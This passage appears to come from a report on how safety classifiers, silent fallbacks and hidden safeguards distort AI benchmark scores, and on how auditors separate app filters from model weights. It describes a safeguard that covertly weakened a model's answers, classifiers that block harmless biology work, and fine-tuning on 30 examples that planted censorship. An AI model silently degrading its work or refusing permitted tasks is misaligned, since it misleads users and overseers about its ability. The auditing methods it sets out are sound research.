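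Artificial Analysis (2026) used only the blended rule. It scored Fable 5 at 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and ranked it first. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

The fallback rate also limits how far a score could drop if refusals counted as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5 had a blended score of 53% and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of tasks. Opus supplied at most 9 points, so Fable 5's score would be between 44% and 53% under that rule. Fable 5 led Opus by a little over 7 points, so it would lose its lead in the worst case. But Opus got fewer than half of the questions right on the whole test. If it did about as well on the diverted ones, it supplied roughly 4 points and Fable 5 would still lead.

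### Selection bias in the own-answers score

The own-answers score leaves out the other model's work, but it can still be higher or lower than the score the first model would get on the whole test. Classifiers divert tasks based on their subject, so the remaining tasks are not a random sample.

Suppose a test has 60 general questions and 40 on biology. Without filters, Model A would get 54 of the general questions and 24 of the biology questions right, a total of 78%. Model B gets 52 and 32 right, a total of 84%. If a filter diverts all the biology questions sent to Model A, Model A's score on the questions it answers itself is 90% (54/60). Model A now seems better than Model B, though it would do worse on the full test.

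The tester can make the comparison fairer by scoring both models on the same 60 questions. Model A then leads by 90% to 87%, which is correct for general questions but provides no evidence about how the models compare on biology.

A comparison by Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, follows this method. Tessl disclosed that it left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0, a difference that Tessl regards as noise. If the refusals counted as zeros, Fable 5 would score about 90.3 on all 943 tasks, and Opus 4.8 would lead unless it averaged below about 32 on the 26 that Fable 5 refused.

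Long tasks probably make the bias worse. An agent on a long task reads and writes more text, so the classifiers have more to flag. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biological data benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. These came after a median of about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, flags came after an average of 27 turns. If the longest tasks are also the hardest, the own-answers score will leave out a disproportionate number of hard tasks.

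The rule also gives developers a bad incentive, because they could raise the own-answers score by having a filter refuse the model's weakest subjects. Similarly, a product can lower its harmful-response rate by blocking more traffic.

### The figures from Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks with verifiable results, developed with more than 250 industry experts. Evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which automatically switches to Opus 4.8, sometimes in the middle of a task.

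The Batch article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% on all tasks together. These figures do not fit together. If *f* is the share of diverted tasks, the overall rate should be:

22.8% × (1 − f) + 17.6% × f = 22.0%

This gives an *f* of about 15%. Rounding could put it anywhere between 14% and 17%, still far from 35%. If the classifiers had diverted 35% of the tasks, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0%.

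The article does not explain the difference. The 35% may count refusals differently from the pass rates, or the numbers may describe different sets of tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, a secondary account, mentions a full leaderboard and another that leaves out tasks requiring licensed software or data. Without an explanation, using the 35% to adjust these pass rates would not give a reliable score that counts refusals as failures.

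The evaluators guarded against selection bias by comparing models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed without another model taking over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of these tasks, almost the same as its 24.0% on the whole test, so they were not noticeably easier for it. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the same tasks.

GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 1 point on that subset and 2 points overall, but both leads may be too small to mean much. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists 122 reference tasks in version 1.1. With that many tasks, a pass rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the June test was of similar size, the small number of tasks matters more than the choice of scoring rule.

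### Why the trigger rates differ so much

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that under 5% of ordinary sessions involve any fallback. On tests, the rate ranges from 2% to nearly 100%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the 2% figure for GDPval-AA, its test of everyday professional work.

| Where Fable 5 was used | Share flagged or diverted | Unit |
|---|---|---|
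| Ordinary use (Anthropic's early data) | Under 5% | Sessions |
| GDPval-AA | 2% | Tasks |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% | Tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Anthropic's run) | 20.9% | Trials |
| GPQA Diamond (calculated above) | 38–44% | Questions |
| ExploitBench | 99% | Attempts |

The classifiers screen for broad subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that it set the classifiers cautiously to release Fable 5 sooner, and that they sometimes flag harmless requests. An exam question about a protein can therefore trigger a fallback even when the answer is harmless.

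A classifier's flag rate can vary widely just because the mix of subjects differs. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of biology and chemistry questions and 1% of everything else. If 3% of ordinary requests are about biology or chemistry, it flags 3.7% of all ordinary requests. On a science test where 45% of the questions are about those subjects, it flags 41%.

The fallback rate also depends on whether it is measured by session, request or answer. A session may contain dozens of requests, and one flag is enough to count it, so the share of requests that trigger a fallback could be well below the share of sessions. But the app stays on Opus after a switch, so the share of answers that come from Opus could be higher than the share of requests that a classifier flagged. An average over all users also hides how much the rate varies between them. For example, a virologist may see a fallback in almost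 every session, while a novelist may never see one.

### A safeguard that users could not see

The three scoring rules work only if the tester knows which tasks a safeguard affected. For the first days after release, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave no notice. It was meant to keep Fable 5 from helping other companies build advanced language models.

In the system card's original wording, quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic said this safeguard would be invisible to users and would not switch to another model. It would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, adding *steering vectors* (sets of numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small number of parameters.

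A tester whose task triggered this safeguard would have recorded the weakened answer as Fable 5's own. Nobody outside Anthropic could have counted the affected tasks, and a low score on a test of AI engineering could have come from either a weak model or a hidden restriction. The safeguard also makes the filter harder to separate from the model, because steering and fine-tuning change the computation that produces the answer. During those requests, Fable 5 was no longer quite the same model as Mythos 5.

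Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect a small share of users, so it probably had little effect on general benchmark scores. Interconnects objected mainly because of trust, arguing that a model is misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without the user being told. It asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to send these requests to a weaker model, as it did for other subjects. Hiding the safeguard helps keep competitors from rewording their requests to avoid it, but researchers with legitimate projects also get no signal when it affects them.

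By June 11, Anthropic had made the change Interconnects suggested. A classifier now flags these requests and triggers the usual fallback to an Opus model, so testers can count them. Interconnects credited the company with moving quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

### How the scores changed after June

Fable 5 was available for only a few days at first. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates the suspension of both models to June 12 and attributes it to a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned with more safeguards.

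Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on benchmarks that Mercor runs. Fable 5's score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on the part of the software test that involves finding faults from a running system's records, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on the part that involves connecting pieces of software. Its score on a separate test of office work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards. If that is right, a June score for "Fable 5" no longer held for some kinds of work when the model returned under the same name.

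Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, and flagged biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. In its report on Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model as comparable to Fable 5 on many tests and better on some. A blended biology score could therefore rise because the fallback model is better, even if Fable 5 has not changed.

The September release kept the June arrangement. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the new system card, Fable and Mythos are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. LatchBio found that the safeguards still blocked many harmless biology tasks, and it recommends setting up a fallback so users do not lose progress.

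Evaluators now differ in how they handle fallbacks. For the tests whose scores changed, Vals AI published one score with fallback and one that counted diverted tasks as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 67.87% on the Vals AI index with fallback and 66.85% when diverted tasks counted as failures, a larger gap than in June. Artificial Analysis still reports a blended score. In September, it gave Fable 5.1 a 66 and stated that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This figure cannot be compared with the 8% for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks. If Opus answers briefly or takes over near the end, its share of tokens will be smaller than its share of tasks.

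Artificial Analysis also put the fallback in the name of a later entry, "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)", so readers can see that the score belongs to a combination. Snorkel AI's leaderboard summaries list models by name alone. On one coding test, Opus 5.5 scored 16.6%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 16.3% and Fable 5.1 14.5%. With scores this close, how a few refused tasks are handled could change the order.

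### Whether either score settles the matter

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that Anthropic's safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. On this view, testing would not settle the question with or without classifiers, because the public cannot use the version without them and Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

Filters-off scores do not describe the product the public receives. Mythos 5's partners, however, used the model with safeguards lifted, so its score does describe the product they received. The score is also relevant to the risk from stolen weights, which Anthropic takes seriously for biological weapons. A stronger objection is that outsiders could not check most of these scores. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute access to early versions of Mythos 5, and the institute found its cyber abilities similar to those of its predecessor,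 Mythos Preview. Such access allows independent measurement, but only by the few organizations that receive it.

Mercor's results support the objection to filters-on scores, as do those from Artificial Analysis, which reported 53% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam in June and 55.5% in September. The difference could come from Anthropic's safeguards, the fallback model or the test procedure. But an outdated score may still have been right when the tester measured it. Anthropic calls its safety results for Fable 5 a snapshot from early June. Testers can deal with most of the problem by giving the date, naming the fallback model and repeating the test after a change.

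Some evaluators could not produce a score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. No scoring rule could have solved this problem, because it resulted from Anthropic's data policy.

The article concludes that evaluators should report how much of a model's capability its users receive. Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 shows this on tests where both have scores. Fable 5's users get nearly all of the capability on SWE-bench Verified but almost none of it for writing exploits. A single number for the whole model would average these results together. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing, for each test, how many tasks the filters diverted and how many the product solved with and without the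 fallback. Readers can then calculate all three scores and use the one that matches how they would use the model.

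## How outsiders can tell which layer acted

Outsiders can sometimes tell from traces in a conversation whether a filter acted. If there are no traces, they can send the same prompts to a company's app, its API and, for an open model, the downloaded weights, then compare the answers.

### Traces in a single conversation

The most direct trace is a *stop reason*, a short code sent to the receiving software to indicate why an answer ended. Chat apps also send these codes to the user's browser, though they rarely display them. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, decrypted this traffic on their own computers for five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each, and compared what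 the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

DeepSeek's server normally ends an answer with the code "stop", but if a filter intervenes, the code is "content_filter". Alibaba's Qwen also returns the stage at which the filter acted, "input" or "output". Users may not see these differences on screen. When DeepSeek's input filter blocked a question, the user saw a short reply with no warning, which could equally have been the model's own refusal.

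An answer that disappears is strong evidence of an output filter. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app began to describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted the text and replaced it with an apology. A language model can only add text, so other software must have removed it. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China. The server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing a content warning. Withdrawn answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the models had mostly finished answering.

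Fixed wording is weaker evidence that a filter acted, because a model can learn a stock phrase. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering, sometimes gives the same "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" when people run it without DeepSeek's app. Conversely, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao displays its block message like an ordinary reply.

Repeating a question can help show where a filter sits, because an input filter checks the same text every time, while an output filter checks a newly written answer. Qwen's input filter blocked 33 questions on all five runs. DeepSeek's output filter blocked answers to 70 questions, in 143 of 350 runs. (One sentence in the paper lists the 143 as input blocks, but the paper's percentages show that they were output blocks.) Across the five services, only 29 of the 349 questions with output blocks were blocked on every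 run. Consistency alone does not prove that a filter exists, since a model can also refuse the same question every time.

A safeguard may also leave no trace at all, like the one that Anthropic originally built into Fable 5 to weaken some answers.

### Submitting text to the filter alone

An auditor can also test a company's filter without a chatbot, as Hartmann and colleagues did with five moderation services. In 2024, other researchers ran television scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the web address where developers submit text for checking. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues tested that endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma on content from real therapy sessions.

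Such a test can show that a filter flags legitimate fiction or therapy. The auditor has to test the ChatGPT app itself to find out whether it would block the same text, because OpenAI may use a different filter or threshold there.

### Comparing an app, an API and downloaded weights

The comparison keeps the weights the same and changes the *wrapper*, meaning all the software around them:

1. The auditor chooses the prompts, including some harmless ones, and defines what counts as a refusal.
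2. The auditor sends every prompt to the app, the API and a local copy of the weights at about the same time, starting a new conversation for each.
3. The auditor repeats each prompt several times in each condition.
4. Graders label the answers without knowing which condition produced them.

Suppose an auditor sends 100 prompts once to each. The app refuses 60, the API 35 and the local weights 25. If we treat the samples as independent, the standard error of the difference between two refusal rates is:

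√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The refusal rates of the app and the API differ by 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 38, so the gap is clear. The API and the local weights differ by 10 points, with an interval of about −3 to 23, so the API may add no refusals.

But the samples are not independent, because each condition received the same prompts. The auditor can pair the results and count the prompts that only the API refused (*b*) and those that only the local model refused (*c*). Prompts with the same result in both conditions do not affect the difference. Its standard error is now:

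√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table shows how the 10-point gap depends on the overlap. The API refuses 35 prompts and the local model 25 in every row.

| Refused by both | Refused only by the API | Refused only by the local model | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 12 | 2 | 3 to 17 points |
| 9 | 26 | 16 | −3 to 23 points |
| 0 | 35 | 25 | −5 to 25 points |

The middle row is roughly what chance would produce, so pairing changes nothing there. The top row is more realistic for two copies of one model, since both should refuse the most alarming prompts and answer the mildest. Pairing removes that shared variation, which makes the same 10-point gap distinguishable from zero. Pairing also gives the auditor a list of 14 prompts to examine.

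Some of those 14 could still be due to chance, because a model may refuse a borderline prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Repeated runs show how often this happens within each condition. If the API refuses a prompt five times out of five and the local model never does, chance is an unlikely explanation. The analysis still has to treat each prompt as one unit, because five runs of 100 prompts are not equivalent to 500 different prompts.

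A gap measures only the refusals that the app added, not how often its filter acted. In the example, the app's filter could have blocked all 60 prompts, including the 35 that the API refused, and the gap would still be 25 points.

### DeepSeek's weights and DeepSeek's app

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed that censorship in DeepSeek-R1 persists when people run the weights privately. They collected questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o and removed any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe or harmful. They then kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored, so that total is not a refusal rate.

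To estimate censorship rates, the researchers had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. None of these results involved DeepSeek's app.

Only 2.7% of the censored answers in the main collection were explicit refusals. The other 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China. For example, one reply to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement said that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. An auditor who searched for phrases like "I cannot answer" would have missed nearly all the censored answers.

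Other researchers have found similar problems with counting refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes models that never refuse but heavily steer their answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that many political answers in Chinese refer the user to official channels or offer heavily qualified help. An app that refuses and a local model that deflects may both withhold the same information, so graders need a category for deflection.

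Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's app blocked 88 of their 240 questions at least once, and codes in the traffic show that filters did the blocking. But the app was running DeepSeek-V3, not R1. Naseh and colleagues also tested V3 on their collection and found that it censored 1,344 of the 10,030 questions, or 13%.

Subtracting 13% from the app's 37% would not give the share that the filters added, because the studies used different questions. Naseh and colleagues also reached V3 through Microsoft's Azure, which may have applied its own filters, though a safety filter is unlikely to have written the 1,296 answers that praised China. The two studies establish that DeepSeek's products have both learned censorship and external filters, but they do not show how much each contributes, because neither study sent the same prompts to both the R1 app and the R1 weights.

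Outsiders can run that comparison on an open model. For closed models, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between behaviour in the weights and external filtering "empirically opaque".

### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write "David Mayer". Willison (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI's API returned all of them normally.

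This is unusually good evidence for a filter in the app. A model that had learned to avoid a name, or was following a system prompt, would normally write a refusal or change the subject, not end the conversation with an error. The API also behaved normally, so the cause was probably not in the weights.

OpenAI confirmed part of this. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the company told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon print the name again. TechCrunch, as quoted by Mind Matters, reported that this was an internal privacy tool and that OpenAI would not give further details.

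It was harder to tell whether the tool checked the request or the answer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the prompt. An input filter could cause this, but so could an output filter if the answer repeated the name. OpenAI's statement that the tool had kept the name out of responses points to an output filter.

The reason for the list also remained uncertain. Several of the people had complained that ChatGPT made false claims about them, and Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI. But reporters found that the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, did not stop the chatbot. Outsiders could tell what kind of component had acted without learning the rule it followed.

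### Election questions in 2024

Before the 2024 elections, the research group AI Forensics found errors in 30% of the answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave to simple election questions. After this research and a request for information from the European Commission, Microsoft and Google added "moderation layers" that made their chatbots refuse such questions, according to AI Forensics.

AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini moderated election prompts with 98% consistency and Copilot with only 50%, while the web version of ChatGPT had no additional election moderation. The audit, which Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail, covered ten languages, the European Parliament election and the US presidential election. Moderation varied considerably by language, so an English-only audit could have given a misleading picture of how well it covered European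 voters.

These consistency figures alone do not show which layer acted, because a system prompt or further training could also make a chatbot refuse. Comparing Gemini's app with its API gives stronger evidence. For AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* (2024), researchers wrote 512 prompts about elections in three German states, sent them repeatedly to several models, and analysed 107,021 answers from two weeks that summer.

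AlgorithmWatch reports that Gemini blocked election questions very effectively in the browser but answered them through the API. The API's answers were inaccurate 45% of the time before the votes in Thuringia and Saxony and 60% of the time before the vote in Brandenburg. Something in the app therefore blocked the questions, most likely a filter, though AlgorithmWatch could not see the app's system prompt. Testing only the app or only the API would have misled an auditor, because most of the app's users never encountered the inaccurate answers, but products built on the API could still give them.

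Later that year, AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* found that election moderation in ChatGPT Search was inconsistent and could change from run to run. Election audits have continued, but many have a different focus. For example, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026) evaluates the accuracy and sourcing of answers and the gaps between languages.

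### Comparisons of apps and APIs published in 2026

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether apps moderate more strictly than APIs. In October 2025 they sent each of 100 sensitive statements and questions once to the web app and the API of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Judges then decided which answer in each pair was more moderated. The table leaves out pairs they judged equal.

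| Judge | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently stricter, but the strength of the evidence depends on who judged the answers. GPT-4o's counts split 18 to 9 and 18 to 13. If neither version were stricter, a split at least as uneven as the first would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second nearly half the time. The human counts are even less conclusive. Only Claude's counts are clearly lopsided, and Claude agreed with the humans on only 14% of ChatGPT's answers.

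The researchers also used a classifier that labelled each answer separately. On average, it marked 82% of app answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. For Gemini the pattern was reversed, and it marked 89% of API answers and 78% of app answers.

The length of the answers may also have influenced the judges. ChatGPT's app wrote answers about twice as long as its API's, while Gemini's app wrote shorter answers than its API. The researchers also placed their instruction in the system prompt for the API but at the start of the user's message in the app. The study gives some reason to think that apps and APIs respond differently to sensitive questions, but Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine from outside which layer was responsible.

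Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a more careful design in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, with five runs in each condition. They submitted each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other, using new browser profiles and, where possible, no search tools.

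On benchmarks that measured accuracy rather than refusals, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the app on average and was more consistent from run to run (96.9% agreement against 94.8%). Most of the benchmarks test mathematics, general knowledge or everyday reasoning, where a safety filter should rarely act. An app and an API can evidently differ for reasons other than a filter, so a small gap in refusals between them is weak evidence of one.

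A large gap between app and API scores can also mislead. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API. That gap is larger than the 25-point gap in the invented example, but nothing in the result suggests that a filter caused it.

### Confounds and the disclosures that would remove them

The app's *system prompt* may be one cause of such gaps. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the apps' prompts to their API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the app, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These averages ignore which version scored higher, so they exceed the 3.4 points above. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. If companies published the exact prompt for each product, with dates, auditors could add it to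 the API or the local model and measure its effect.

The app and the API may also run different versions of the model. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the closest API model they could find but could not confirm that the weights were the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that companies often update models without announcing it. A version identifier attached to every answer, in apps as well as APIs, would solve this problem.

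Search can change the text a filter checks. After setting aside questions that DeepSeek's app blocked on input, Ablove and colleagues found that it blocked the answer on 73.5% of turns where it completed a web search and 11.7% of turns where it skipped the search. This may be because the app searches more often for sensitive questions. Even so, comparing an app that searches with a locally run model that cannot would mix the effects of the filter and the search. To separate the two, auditors would need the app to show when it searched and let them turn search off.

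*Altered copies of the weights* can mislead people who test open models. DeepSeek released six smaller models with "DeepSeek-R1" in their names, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. They censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. Someone who ran one of them on a laptop might conclude that all of R1's censorship came from the app. The AI search company Perplexity also trained R1 further and released the resulting model, which censored none of the questions.

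Small changes in training can also add censorship. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. The resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Auditors therefore need the exact name of the weights and a checksum, a short code calculated from a file to show whether anyone has changed it. API hosts would have to disclose the same information, along with any filters they add.

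An undisclosed fallback could make one model's refusal look like another's. Companies can prevent this by naming the model that wrote each answer, as Claude Code did in its logs when Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5. Disclosure doesn't remove random variation, so auditors have to measure it with repeated runs. Companies can make this easier by permitting automated tests of their apps. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their web prompts by hand after ChatGPT and Gemini rejected their automated ones.

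A company could help outsiders tell which layer acted by providing a short record of each turn that lists the model version, the system prompt version, any tools used and any filter that acted. The record would also need to show whether the filter checked the request or the answer. If companies worry that detailed verdicts would help people evade the filters, they could tell ordinary users only that a filter acted and reserve the full record for vetted auditors. Auditors could then count the blocks directly instead of inferring them from the gap between two refusal rates.
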